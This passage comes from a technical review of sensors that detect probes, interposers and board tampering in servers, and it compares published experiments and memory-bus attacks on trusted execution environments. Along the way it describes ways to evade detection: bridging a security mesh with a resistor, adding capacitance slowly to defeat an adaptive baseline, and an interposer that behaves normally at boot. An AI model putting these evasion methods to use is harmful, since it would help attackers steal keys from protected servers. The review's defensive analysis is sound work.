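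Scores against different references are not strictly comparable, because the group compared the curves only in a narrow band around each simulated resonance. Each design would therefore need its own threshold. The five-capacitor board scored 21.3 against its own reference, so a threshold between 21.3 and 60.2 would have worked for that design. But the group had only one physical board at each stage, so the results don't show how much the scores of genuine copies would vary.

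The simulation also depends on the small inductance and resistance of each capacitor, which even the manufacturer may not know exactly. To imitate counterfeit parts, the group changed these values in the simulation by factors of 10 and 1.3, and the scores rose to between 856 and 1,205. Because the scores are so sensitive to these values, a genuine board will look counterfeit if the verifier guesses them badly.

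One capacitor in this experiment was on the neighbouring 3.3-volt net. Adding it raised the board's score against the two-capacitor simulation from 23.8 to 41.8, so a measurement on one supply net can reveal a change on another. The effect was much weaker than for parts on the measured net, and the capacitor was 10 microfarads, twenty million times the capacitance of a 0.5-picofarad tap.

### Chiplets that share a power supply

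The same approach works inside a package. Many large processors and GPUs now consist of several chiplets mounted side by side on a slab of silicon whose fine wires connect them. Engineers also call this slab an interposer, but it is a normal part of the product, unlike the board that an attacker inserts under a memory module. In this section, "silicon interposer" refers to the slab.

*ChipletQuake* (Khalaj Monfared, Saadat Safa and Tajik, 2025) used a large AMD FPGA made of three programmable chiplets and a stack of memory. One chiplet was filled with 32 blocks, each containing a circuit that draws current and a voltage sensor. The sensor sends a signal edge down a chain of delay elements and records how far it gets in a fixed time. The edge travels less far when the supply voltage drops. Because the chiplets share a power network, a change in a neighbouring chiplet alters the voltage response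 in the chiplet that holds the sensors, even without a signal wire between them.

To decide whether two sets of readings differ, the group used Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average of each set, s its standard deviation and n the number of readings. They counted a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a difference. With 1,000 readings in each set, a shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough, so the test is very sensitive, but a slow temperature drift between the two sets would trigger it just as easily.

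The sensors could distinguish an encryption circuit from a neural network in the neighbouring chiplet. They also detected a change in the wiring of an otherwise identical design two chiplets away, and a hidden circuit that leaks an encryption key through its power consumption. Repeated measurements of the clean encryption circuit stayed within the limit. A sensor that detects rewiring will also detect legitimate changes, so the owner of a programmable chip would have to enrol the chip again after each update.

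For the tampering test on the silicon interposer, the group compared a configuration that used 129 of the interposer's built-in wires between two chiplets with one that used 133. They did not cut, probe or replace anything. The sensors detected the difference, but using four more wires also changes the circuits at both ends of each added wire, and those circuits connect directly to the power supply. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can detect a small change in configuration, but much weaker evidence that it can detect a physical probe on one of the wires, which would add some capacitance and no new circuits in the chiplets.

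### What a tap on a bus would do to the power network

Most of these experiments added, removed or replaced parts that connect directly to the power supply. *PDNPulse* excludes modified signal traces on the ground that functional tests can find them, and it assumes that an implant needs power from the board. But an eavesdropper's probe usually draws power from the eavesdropper's own equipment, and a passive tap needs no power.

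Only the serial-cable test in ImpedanceVerif attached something to signal pins. It produced a clear shift of 22.42 milliohms, and smaller shifts of 3 to 7 milliohms at lower frequencies. The attachment was a working serial adapter with receive, transmit and ground wires, a much heavier load than a probe designed to be hard to detect. The ground wire may have contributed substantially to the shift by giving current another path. The test also used a development board's slow port rather than a memory bus, and ImpedanceVerif did not repeat it with lighter loads to find where detection fails.

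A rough calculation suggests that measuring the power network's impedance would not reveal a small tap. A good supply has low impedance, so a small load in parallel barely changes it. An attachment of impedance Zt in parallel with a supply network of impedance Z changes the network's impedance by about Z²/Zt. At 500 MHz, a 0.5-picofarad tap has an impedance of 637 ohms. If it were connected straight to a supply network of 0.1 ohms, the change would be 0.016 milliohms, about a hundred times smaller than the day-to-day variation of the untouched board. On a 50-ohm trace, the same tap reflects 12.5% of a 100-picosecond edge.

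A transistor actually separates the tap from the power network. It connects the line to the input/output supply through some tens of ohms when the chip drives the line high, and disconnects it when the chip drives the line low. On an unpowered board, the line is linked to the supply only by the stray capacitance of the switched-off circuits and any resistors between the two. The tap is even harder to detect at lower frequencies, where an on-chip sensor senses the board best, because its impedance is over 6,000 ohms at 50 MHz. Its effect is larger at a resonance. If the network's impedance rises to 1 ohm at 500 MHz, a directly connected tap could change it by up to 1.6 milliohms, about as much as the untouched board varied.

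*SenTrojan* (2026), a study of malicious circuits in sensors, similarly warns from the attacker's perspective that impedance checks may miss small modifications, such as a change in wire length.

An interposer under a memory module is a better target for this kind of sensing, because the module's power also passes through it. Changes in series stand out on a low-impedance network, as the 10-milliohm resistor did. If an interposer adds 1 nanohenry to each of 20 power contacts in parallel, the total added inductance is 0.05 nanohenrys, which has an impedance of 31 milliohms at 100 MHz. A sensor on the module could measure most of that impedance. A sensor on the processor's side could measure it only if it used the supply that feeds the module, and even then all the capacitors on the board would be in parallel with it and could hide it.

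A regulator largely isolates the networks on its two sides, and Mosavirik and colleagues point out that a sensor on the core supply cannot detect changes to the input/output supply. The motherboard in the bench tests had more than 30 separate supply voltages. A DDR5 module has its own regulator, which would stand between the memory chips and any sensor on the main board. Power sensing can therefore cover a whole board from one point only if the board has simple supplies or the change is large enough to couple from one supply to another. None of these experiments placed an interposer under a memory module or a probe on a memory trace.

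## Monitoring slow management buses and dedicated guard traces

A memory clock gives a detector more than a billion rising edges a second to measure. An I2C bus running at 400 kHz gives it 400,000 a second, and only during short bursts of management traffic, often with long idle periods between them. Such buses are also easier to attack, because neither I2C nor SPI has built-in encryption or authentication, and an attacker needs only a few wires and a microcontroller, which can be less than 2 mm across.

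A chip on an I2C bus can only pull a wire down to zero volts. When no chip is pulling, a pull-up resistor brings the wire back to the supply voltage by charging the whole trace and every chip on it. With a 2,200-ohm resistor and a total capacitance of 100 picofarads (pF), the voltage takes about 150 nanoseconds to rise halfway. SPI chips drive the wire in both directions, so their edges can be as short as about a nanosecond even when the clock is slow.

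### Fast edges on a slow bus

A reflectometer such as the one Xu and colleagues built needs fast edges, not a fast clock, so a slower clock makes the measurement take longer but doesn't reduce its resolution. A slower clock also gives echoes more time to return before the next edge. On a 25 MHz SPI clock line, successive edges are 20 nanoseconds apart, long enough for an echo to return from 1.5 metres away.

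The sensor has to send its own fast edges because the rising edges of I2C are far too slow for reflectometry. Chips built for 400 kHz operation must filter out pulses shorter than 50 nanoseconds, so a sensor could send a 1-nanosecond pulse between messages without any chip reading it as data.

The branches to the chips are a bigger problem. If a 50-ohm trace meets a side branch of the same impedance, a third of the wave's voltage reflects as a dip, as it does at an interposer's branch to a test pad, and two thirds continues down each path. If the far end of the branch is open, it reflects the wave arriving there at full voltage. Two thirds of that reflection passes back through the junction, and the sensor records a second echo at +44% of the original wave's voltage.

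Anything beyond the junction also becomes harder to detect, because both the outgoing wave and the returning echo lose a third of their voltage there. Three such branches leave 9% of the echo, so a 0.5 pF tap that would reflect 12.5% of a 100-picosecond edge on a plain trace would return about 1.1%. These figures apply when each branch is longer than about 7.5 mm. Shorter branches act more like small capacitors and reflect less. An I2C line also usually has no matching resistor at its end, so echoes last longer.

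The best test of reflectometry on a shared, slow bus used the Controller Area Network (CAN), the cable bus that connects a vehicle's electronic control units. In *CAN Radar*, Rumez, Dürrwang and colleagues (2019) looked for unauthorised devices on this bus. They first considered measuring its resistance. With two units attached, the resistance is 59.9 ohms, set almost entirely by the two 120-ohm terminating resistors. A third unit with a typical input resistance of 70,000 ohms lowers the total by only 0.05 ohms. A network analyser did little better, barely registering an added device in the laboratory.

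Reflectometry worked better, probably because it separates the branches by the arrival time of their echoes. It also works when no unit is sending, so it could check a parked car. Rumez and colleagues compared four ways of scoring a new echo pattern against the reference, using a simulated vehicle network with seven control units. The mean squared error, which is closely related to DIVOT's tamper score, missed the change at one unit. Cross-correlation was only partly reliable at two. Coherence analysis, which measures how well a linear function of the reference predicts the new signal at each frequency, detected the change at all seven.

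A control unit is a much heavier load than a light probe, though. Its 16 pF on a 120-ohm cable produces an echo with about 77 times the area of the echo from a 0.5 pF tap on a 50-ohm trace. The study is good evidence that a branched, idle bus does not in itself prevent detection, but it doesn't show that a light probe on a circuit board would be detectable. Eydenberg and Haas (2025) applied machine learning to the problem in *Using Machine Learning to Detect and Locate Rogue Devices from Time-Domain Reflectometry*.

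### What the messages can reveal

A cheap monitor can read every message on a slow bus, which raises the question of whether electrical sensing is needed. *SentryBus* (More, Batista and colleagues, 2026) studied how much a monitor next to the processor could learn from I2C traffic. A microcontroller sat between an optical health sensor and the processor that reads it 50 times a second. It collected the sensor's readings and passed them to the processor.

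This interposer was almost undetectable from the traffic. It preserved the schedule and contents of the readings, and its delay was at most 0.842% of the time taken to serve each one. Statistics on how the data changed from one reading to the next were no help either, because they differed between clean recording sessions. More and colleagues have not yet run controlled attacks, so they give no detection rate.

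Their analysis of the attacker's position on the bus is still useful. A device wired in parallel can't reliably alter a sensor's reply, because it competes electrically with the genuine sensor, so an attacker who wants to change data needs an interposer or a replacement chip. A replacement chip that answers at the right address and behaves correctly may leave no digital evidence.

A tap that only listens also leaves no sign in the bus messages, but all of these attachments change the line electrically. With an interposer, the processor's wires end at the interposer instead of the sensor, so a reflectometer should measure a different length and load. Message monitoring is better suited to detecting when a chip that has been on the bus since enrolment starts sending commands it shouldn't.

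### A timing detector for low-speed pins

*Physical Attack Detection and On-Demand Protection for Hardware Security*, a 2026 Columbia thesis, describes a detector for general-purpose input/output pins, the slow pins that chips use for control signals and management buses. The detector uses a time-to-digital converter, a circuit that converts a short time interval into a number. A common version counts how many small delay elements a signal edge passes through before a stop signal arrives. A probe delays the edge, which changes the count. The pin keeps working during the measurement.

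Slow lines magnify this delay. On the I2C wire described above, a 0.5 pF probe delays the halfway point of the rising edge by 0.76 nanoseconds, about sixty times the 12.5 picoseconds it would add on a 50-ohm line with matched ends. Slow lines also magnify other timing errors. If the input's switching voltage drifts up by 1%, the measured edge moves by 2.2 nanoseconds, about three times as far as the probe moved it.

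The Columbia design cancels this drift by comparing the pin circuit with its on-chip replica. The replica is made in the same process and has nearly the same temperature and supply voltage, so its timing should drift in much the same way. The remaining timing difference comes mostly from whatever is attached to the real pin.

Like PACTOR's temperature sensor, the replica can't correct for changes on the board. If the combined capacitance of the chips and copper on the bus changes by 0.5% as the server warms up, the effect is as large as the probe's. Management buses also often connect to removable parts, such as memory modules and power supplies. Replacing one of these can change the load by several picofarads, and the bus must then be enrolled again. Columbia has embargoed the full thesis until January 2028, and the public abstract gives no detection threshold or error rate.

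### Measuring the resistance of the copper

A reset line or a configuration pin may stay at one voltage for months, which leaves a timing detector with no edges to measure but makes a simple resistance measurement possible. In *Active Protection against PCB Physical Tampering*, Paley, Hoque and Bhunia describe a circuit that monitors the resistance of paths on the board. It is meant to protect a device already in use against attackers who add or replace components, snoop on a trace or bypass a connection.

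A copper trace 10 cm long, 0.15 mm wide and 35 micrometres thick has a resistance of about 0.32 ohms. A current of 1 milliamp produces a voltage drop of 0.32 millivolts along it, which a slow, precise circuit can measure easily. If an attacker solders a thick wire along 1 cm of the trace, the resistance falls by up to 10%. However, copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a 10-degree change in temperature changes it by about 4%, and the detector needs a temperature correction or a similar trace for comparison.

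Cuts, bypasses and inserted components change the current's path, so this method should catch them. It is much less suited to detecting eavesdropping. The 100,000-ohm active probe from the DDR4 experiments would draw 33 microamps from a 3.3-volt line and change the voltage drop along this trace by about 10 microvolts. A purely capacitive tap would draw no steady current.

On a fast data line, the constantly changing signal would swamp such a small voltage, and the measuring circuit would load the line. The method cannot work on PCIe lines because they have series capacitors.

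Resistance sensing is already sold commercially for tamper-resistant enclosures. Thales' *Mesh Sensor* is a circuit design that chip makers can build into their own chips. It monitors up to 16 inputs in turn, compares each with a low and a high threshold, and responds in under 100 microseconds. The inputs connect to traces used only for sensing.

### Traces laid only for sensing

A guard trace runs over or around something worth protecting, so that an intruder has to cut, move or touch it to get in. It carries no data. A security mesh uses long, winding guard traces to cover the whole inside surface of a case. Payment terminals, cash machines and hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that store cryptographic keys) use meshes and erase their secrets when one breaks.

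A dedicated guard trace is much easier to monitor than a bus. The sensor can send any edge at any time and average the measurements for as long as needed, and there are no chips along the trace to add echoes. The designer can also end the trace with a resistor that matches its impedance.

An attacker can defeat a simple resistance check by bridging part of the mesh with a resistor of the right value and then cutting out the bypassed section. Reflectometry makes this harder because the bridge changes the path length and its solder joints add reflections. *Active Tamper Detection Circuit Based on the Analysis of Pulse Response* (Vasile, Svasta and colleagues, 2017) uses a mesh's response to a pulse to detect intrusion. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2025) describes a full reflectometer for mesh monitoring,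 built from parts costing less than €10.

Their circuit is built around an ordinary microcontroller, the STM32G474RE. Its high-resolution timer triggers a pulse, and a driver chip sharpens the pulse's edge before it enters the mesh. According to Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026), the driver is an HDMI redriver, a chip whose fast amplifiers normally make up for losses in video cables. The microcontroller's two analogue-to-digital converters record the echoes, and the timer controls when they sample. Like DIVOT, the circuit builds the waveform from many pulses, so slow converters are enough.

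Götte and Scheuermann report a time resolution and a rise time both better than 200 picoseconds, 25 times better than previous work. At a signal speed of 15 cm per nanosecond, this resolution is enough to distinguish features about 1.5 cm apart. A smaller feature still alters the echo, but the sensor can't resolve its shape.

They made a six-layer measurement board and plugged in four-layer test boards, each with four meshes. They labelled about 120 specimens with barcodes. The published board did not have a working driver chip, so they soldered on four different candidates by hand. In each series, the sensor first measured itself with the mesh disconnected, then recorded 12 sets of echoes, with a mean and a standard deviation for every point. Measuring itself first presumably helps separate drift in the electronics from changes in the mesh.

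The attacks included touching a trace with an oscilloscope probe and soldering fine wires to it. A simple classifier detected them with no false negatives. Hackaday adds that the circuit responded to temperature and could tell apart copies of the same mesh, so an attacker could not simply swap in a duplicate.

Sensitivity to temperature is a weakness in an alarm that erases keys. The paper's abstract gives no false-alarm rate, which is needed to interpret the lack of false negatives because a classifier that always raised the alarm would also have none. The number of attacks matters too, since even 30 detections in 30 attempts would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. To reduce false alarms, the design erases data only after several consecutive measurements show a significant change.

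That takes time. According to the notes that Götte and Scheuermann published with the design, the laboratory set-up saved a series about every 30 seconds. Much of this may be spent copying data to a computer, and a finished product could be faster, but 30 seconds is far longer than the resistance sensor's 100 microseconds. A slow response matters less for a mesh than for a data bus, because an attacker needs time to drill through the case and then still has to reach the secrets.

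Other researchers can check this work more easily than most, because Götte and Scheuermann released the board designs, software and raw data. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which published the paper, gave the package its "Artifacts Functional" badge in 2026.

Using ordinary circuit boards as test meshes also seems fair. CCC's talk *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild* surveys commercial devices and finds that most meshes are made with standard rigid or flexible board processes and have features of 0.5 mm or larger. Gaps of that size leave room for a very fine drill. Hackaday notes that getting past the reflectometer would take great skill and custom tools, such as a non-conductive drill bit.

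### What a guard trace leaves open

A guard trace detects interference with itself, which is only indirect evidence of an attack on the signal it protects. It can stop someone from scraping down to a buried bus or drilling to a via, but not from tapping the same signal at a connector outside the guarded area, where the attacker doesn't have to cross the trace. For example, a mesh on the motherboard would register no change if someone fitted an interposer in a memory socket.

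A near-field probe may disturb the guard trace's echo if it comes within a fraction of a millimetre of the trace, but a guard trace a centimetre away would not detect it.

Enclosing the whole server in a mesh would cover the connectors too, but a mesh suits a sealed payment terminal better than a machine that needs large openings for air and cables. Technicians also open servers to replace parts, so the operator would need a trusted way to switch the alarm off, which an insider could abuse. The monitor also has to run while the server is unplugged, since an attacker would prefer to work then, so it normally needs a battery. Some designs avoid the battery by deriving the device's key from the electrical properties of the cover, so that a damaged cover produces the wrong key.

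### Signals that cryptography cannot protect

Physical sensing is most valuable where encryption is impossible, which is true of fewer signals than the lack of protection on management buses suggests. Harrison and colleagues' criterion is whether both ends of a connection can run a cryptographic protocol. A management controller can check a signature on the firmware it loads over SPI. On some servers, anyone who attaches a small device to the controller's serial console and sends an "enter" keystroke gains full control, but the console could require a password.

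The trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that stores keys and records which software a machine has started. By default, most TPMs send keys to the processor unencrypted, and people with inexpensive equipment have read disk-encryption keys off the bus. This exposure is also avoidable. The TPM standard has included optional protection for years, but as of 2018 hardly any driver software used it.

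Simple logic, push-buttons, analogue controls and power regulators can't take part in such protocols. Attackers can exploit some of the signals these parts send or receive. In an attack on the Xbox 360 games console, they first slowed the processor, in some versions of the attack by sending I2C commands to the chip that controlled its clock. They then pulsed the reset line so briefly that the processor, instead of restarting, misread the result of a security check and accepted altered software. Microsoft eventually stopped the attack with random delays, repeated checks and better filtering of the reset signal inside the chip.

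An attacker can also use the reset line to deceive a TPM. By separating the TPM's reset line from the processor's, the attacker can restart the TPM alone and feed it false records of the software the machine is running. Harrison and colleagues argue that the real flaw is that the TPM doesn't check who is initialising it, and that a better protocol could fix this without guarding the wire. That seems right for new designs, but it doesn't help servers already in use.

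For existing designs and simple signals, MITRE's guidance on embedded devices treats physical hardening of the board as a fallback where bus encryption isn't feasible, and warns that it will slow skilled attackers but may not deter them. Reset lines are good candidates for sensing because they are static, so a detector can measure their resistance or send test pulses too short to trigger a reset. Isolating a reset line also requires cutting the trace or lifting a pin, which changes the line far more than a light probe does. The feedback line of a power regulator is harder to monitor directly because a test pulse could disturb the small analogue voltage that sets the regulator's output. A guard trace over that line would be safer, provided the attacker can't reach the same voltage at an exposed component nearby.

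## How the reported thresholds compare with real probes and interposers

Researchers have tested these sensors on memory clocks, chip-to-chip links, security meshes and power networks, and report the results in picofarads, milliohms and percentages. The table lists the main experiments. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Experiment | Line or board, and speed | Smallest disturbance detected | Time per decision | Sample | Error rate | Conditions varied |
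|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, DIVOT | 25 cm traces, 156.25 MHz | Magnetic probe near a trace | 50 microseconds | 6 traces on one board, 8,192 measurements | Under 0.06%, for telling traces apart | Heat (0.14%), vibration (0.27%), nearby circuit (0.06%) |
| Xu and colleagues, clock detector | DDR4 clock line, 1.2 GHz | Active probe, 0.6 pF | 8 microseconds | 1 board, 1 module, 2 interposers | — | Sudden cooling |
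| Xu and colleagues, single-chip reflectometer | 193 cm HDMI cable, 1 ns pulse | Bend in the cable | 56 milliseconds to 5.6 seconds (calculated) | 1 cable | — | — |
| PACTOR | Four-channel link, 2.5 Gb/s | 0.5 pF | — | — | — | Temperature |
| TinyPAD | Link at 8 Gb/s per lane | 0.2 pF | — | — | — | Rated for −40 to 125 °C |
| Ring-oscillator sensor | Wires inside a chip | 0.02 pF | — | Simulation only | — | — |
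| Götte and Scheuermann | Security mesh, edges under 200 ps | Probe contact or fine soldered wire | About 30 seconds per series | About 120 specimens | No missed attacks; false alarms — | Mesh copy, driver chip |
| ImpedanceVerif | Chip's power network, 100 Hz to 588 MHz | Three capacitors removed | A few seconds | One board design | No false alarms, with a threshold chosen afterwards | Day, radio shielding |
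| *PDNPulse* | Unpowered boards, 300 kHz to 3 GHz | One transistor of a different model | Bench inspection | Seven designs, 4 to 39 boards each | None in most tests; a single threshold failed on one design | Production batch, resoldering |

Most of these figures can't be meaningfully ranked against one another. DIVOT's 0.06% is how often the detector mistakes one trace for another, while the picofarad figures give the smallest load a sensor is reported to detect. A one-milliohm change in a power network has no fixed equivalent on a signal trace. Even the picofarad figures differ in meaning. TinyPAD's 0.2 picofarads (pF) is a reported limit, whereas 0.6 pF is the capacitance of the only probe that Xu's group touched to the DDR4 clock, so the clock detector's real limit could be lower.

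The number of false alarms also depends on how often the sensor makes a decision. *PDNPulse* suggests setting the alarm threshold at the average distance between genuine boards plus three standard deviations. If those distances follow a normal distribution, about 0.13% of genuine comparisons will exceed the threshold. A buyer who inspects 10,000 boards once each would have to recheck roughly 13 good ones, which is acceptable. A sensor with the same error rate that made 20,000 decisions a second would raise about 27 false alarms every second.

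The clock detector, PACTOR and TinyPAD each have a reported detection threshold given as a capacitance on a board-level line, so they can be roughly compared with real probes. LaMeres's 1.5 pF logic-analyser probe is well above all three thresholds. A soldered branch 5 mm long adds about 0.6 pF, so it should be detectable too, though only just by PACTOR. A resistive tip with 0.05 pF of stray capacitance would be below all three thresholds, as would a near-field loop, which adds almost no capacitance. DIVOT is the only sensor on a signal trace that has detected such a loop.

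Neither PACTOR nor TinyPAD reports a decision time, so even these two are hard to compare. If random noise limits detection, TinyPAD's entire improvement over PACTOR could come from measuring about six times as long.

### False alarms in a monitor that never stops

DIVOT makes a decision every 50 microseconds, or 20,000 a second. If its 0.06% error rate applies to an untouched line, it raises 12 false alarms a second.

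The designer can require several bad decisions in a row before the alarm sounds. If the errors are independent, the rate of false alarms is approximately

F = r·pᵏ

where r is the number of decisions per second, p is the chance of a false alarm at each decision, and k is the number of bad decisions required. With k = 4, the rate drops to one false alarm in about 12 years. A strong tap still sets off the alarm within about 200 microseconds.

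An operator with 625 servers and 16 monitored lines in each has 10,000 lines. If each line raises a false alarm once every twelve years on average, the operator would get one about every 11 hours. Requiring a fifth bad decision before an alarm would reduce this to one false alarm every two years across all the lines.

The rule does little harm to detection as long as the tap stays in place. If a faint tap causes a bad decision only 10% of the time, again independently, four in a row would still occur after about half a second on average. That is too slow to protect a key already crossing the bus, but fast enough to catch a device left in place for a week.

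Both results depend heavily on errors being independent of one another. DIVOT's own measurements already weaken the first result. The average interval between false alarms falls from 12 years to five months at the 0.14% error rate from the oven test, and to 11 days at the 0.27% rate from the vibration test. These shorter intervals still assume independent errors.

Even a slight correlation between errors makes runs of false alarms much more frequent. If each false alarm were followed by another 10% of the time, four in a row would occur about every minute and a half.

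In a server, the connection would probably be much stronger, because the causes of error last far longer than 50 microseconds. A fan that shakes the board 100 times a second pushes it in one direction for 5 milliseconds at a time, or 100 decisions. A processor takes minutes to warm up, and the aging of a trace or transistor is permanent. The designer could space the decisions a minute apart, which would deal with the fan but not with a warm afternoon. It would also give an intruder at least three minutes before any alarm.

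The published data cover too little time to establish the real false-alarm rate. The 8,192 measurements, at 50 microseconds each, amount to about 0.4 seconds of monitoring. To support a claim of one false alarm in 12 years, researchers would have to run many sensors in working servers for months and record the number and timing of errors.

### When the reference goes out of date

A sensor compares the line with an enrolled reference, and both the sensor and the line change with age. Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the sensor itself can drift in *NonSense*. They stressed an FPGA for up to 535 hours at 85 °C, with its core voltage 20% above normal, and took every reading in a chamber at 25 °C.

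A ring oscillator on the chip slowed by 2.6%. The reading from a time-to-digital converter, the kind of circuit that the Columbia detector for slow pins uses, fell by 44%, from 58.0 delay elements to 32.4. More than three quarters of each change came in the first 100 hours.

The stress was deliberately harsh, and a server in normal use would take much longer to drift as far. But sensors on a bus must detect very small changes. If the delay line in the DDR4 clock detector slowed by 2.6%, its balance point of about 156 picoseconds would move by 4 picoseconds, over half the largest shift that the 0.6 pF probe should cause. The Columbia design compares the pin with a replica on the same chip, which cancels ageing only if both age at the same rate. If the replica switches less often than the pin, they may age at different rates.

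Cetin and colleagues placed 79 time-to-digital converters across another FPGA and varied the temperature from 0 to 80 °C. At the same temperature, some ran faster than at room temperature and others ran slower, so a single temperature correction would not have suited them all. Custom sensors with identical layouts should vary less than circuits in an FPGA, but a designer would have to check this for every lane.

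The correction also requires a working temperature sensor. In the ageing experiment, the FPGA's built-in sensor read 30.5 °C at the start and 36.5 °C after 14 hours of stress, although the chamber was at 25 °C for both readings. Some of that rise may have been real heating of the chip. From the 36-hour reading onwards, the sensor returned a code corresponding to −273.15 °C, and the group observed no alarm. A detector like PACTOR, whose threshold depends on temperature, would have applied the cold threshold to a warm chip. Cetin and colleagues recommend separate checks for invalid or stuck readings.

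Ageing can also change a board's reflections. *The High Voltage Splitter board for the JUNO SPMT system* (2025), which describes electronics for a neutrino detector, reports an accelerated ageing test at 100 °C. Reflections on the board's channels were at most 0.3% of the signal before the test and exceeded 1% on several channels afterwards. This was a single high-voltage board, very different from a server motherboard, so the size of the change is only a rough guide. Still, an increase of 0.7 percentage points is ten times the calculated echo of a weakly coupled near-field loop.

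Humidity can slow a trace over days. Fibreglass board material absorbs a little water, which has about 20 times the material's permittivity, the property that determines a trace's capacitance. If water filled 0.1% of the material's volume, it could add up to about 10 picoseconds to a buried trace's delay of 1 nanosecond, as much as a 0.4 pF tap would add. DIVOT's tests covered heat, vibration and interference, but not humidity.

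When a technician removes and reinserts a memory module, the signal delay changes suddenly because the contacts land in slightly different places. A shift of 0.2 mm changes the delay by about 1.3 picoseconds, which is small compared with the effect of an interposer but nearly 20 times the effect of the near-field loop.

Reseating also complicates the best evidence on interposers. Xu and colleagues had to remove and refit the DDR4 module to insert each interposer. They do not report refitting the module without an interposer as a control, although this would have been easy to do. The resoldering test in *PDNPulse* was a control of this kind. The interposers probably caused most of the shift in the DDR4 experiment, because they add much more copper than a misplaced contact does.

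Replacing a module changes the line much more than reseating it does, so the operator has to enrol the line again after a replacement, when a technician has had the server open and might have added something else.

A detector that keeps its original reference for years needs a loose threshold, or ageing will set it off. Continually updating the reference allows a tighter threshold, but the detector will then accept any change that happens slowly enough. For example, if it allows the edge to move by 2 picoseconds a day, an attacker could in principle add 0.08 pF a day and reach 0.5 pF within a week.

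Cetin and colleagues advise recalibrating only under trusted conditions and within fixed bounds. On a bus, the detector could adjust its baseline to follow gradual drift, but only within 5 picoseconds of the first enrolment. An attacker could then hide at most about 0.2 pF of added capacitance on a matched 50-ohm line, or somewhat more if natural drift had shifted the delay in the opposite direction. The operator would have to enrol the line again, under supervision, whenever natural ageing reached the limit.

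None of these schemes detects a tap that was already in place at enrolment. This matters especially for the DDR4 clock detector, which tunes its delay line every time the system starts. If it adopted each new setting, an interposer fitted while the power was off would look normal. To catch it, the detector would have to keep the old setting and compare it with the new one at startup. Even then, a difference could be caused by an interposer, a drop in temperature or a refitted module.

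### The interposers in published attacks

Attackers have good reason to fit an interposer while the power is off. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes Membuster, an attack in which the attacker installs an interposer in the memory socket before the system boots. A repeater chip on the interposer copies the command signals to a recorder. The addresses are unencrypted, and their pattern can reveal what a protected program is doing.

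Membuster and its successors target trusted execution environments (TEEs), processor features that isolate a program or a virtual machine and encrypt its memory. Even someone who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read that memory. Intel's TEEs are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. A TEE also provides attestation, a signed report that lets a remote customer check that the software is running on a genuine, protected processor.

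Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of an interposer set-up at around $170,000. Three attacks published in 2025 cut that cost to $1,000 or less.

WireTap uses a passive interposer, which records traffic on a DDR4 bus without changing it. Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that the attack extracts cryptographic keys from the memory traffic of SGX-protected servers. The equipment cost about $1,000. The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted value. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that an eavesdropper who records enough predictable data can build a dictionary that maps encrypted values to the originals.

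TEE.fail extends this approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers, for under $1,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine whose security status was fully up to date. The key let them sign false reports for SGX and TDX and run supposedly protected software without protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, so GPU workloads falsely appeared to be running in a protected environment. They recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, despite a recent feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software.

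Battering RAM is the cheapest of the three devices and the only active one. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the DDR4 interposer, says it costs under 50 euros. It can redirect memory addresses, which lets an attacker read, corrupt or replay encrypted memory under both SGX and SEV-SNP. Its designers told The Hacker News (2025) that it passes every signal through unchanged at startup and that the attacker switches it to its malicious mode later.

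That delay gets the device past the existing checks. In 2024 the same team published BadRAM, which also made two addresses lead to the same memory, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a study of a different attack on AMD processors, notes that the newer interposer evades the resulting check for duplicate addresses because the processor runs it only at boot.

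These attacks also undermine *PDNPulse*'s argument for leaving out signal traces, that functional tests would find any change to them. WireTap and TEE.fail are passive, and the servers kept working well enough for the attackers to extract their keys.

### What the vendors and researchers propose

Intel and AMD both place such attacks outside their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are meant to resist. Intel's notice on TEE.fail covers its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6, and repeats Intel's position on WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits members of the Battering RAM team, takes the same position.

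Vendors sometimes release fixes for attacks that are out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but AMD released fixes as an extra layer of defence. The difference may be that AMD could address that problem with updates, whereas the Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that software or firmware updates cannot patch theirs. Intel pointed customers to an additional memory-encryption feature on some Xeon processors and urged them to protect their machines physically.

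The more fundamental of the two kinds of mitigation that Chuang and colleagues propose is to stop using deterministic encryption. Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers did not use it, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted the weaker method to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing processors, so this mitigation requires new hardware. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on how to make non-deterministic encryption scale.

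The other proposal is to check where the machine is. A customer could demand proof that the processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only processors on a list of those known to be in safe places. Several blockchain services have begun to adopt these measures. The problem was acute for them because they let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as its attestation was valid.

Location checks are sensible, but they rely on trusting everyone who works in the building. A technician with a few minutes alone beside an approved server would pass all of them. Chuang and colleagues do not list bus sensing among their mitigations, but it could fill that gap if it can detect the probes and interposers a technician might attach.

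### Whether a sensor would detect these devices

The boot check does not detect the Battering RAM interposer in its pass-through mode, because the check examines which memory cells the addresses reach and the interposer does not change the addresses. But its copper, contacts and switching parts are still in the signal path, and they delay and load the lines in every mode. A 10 mm detour at a matched impedance delays a signal by 67 picoseconds, over ten times the delay from TinyPAD's smallest detectable load.

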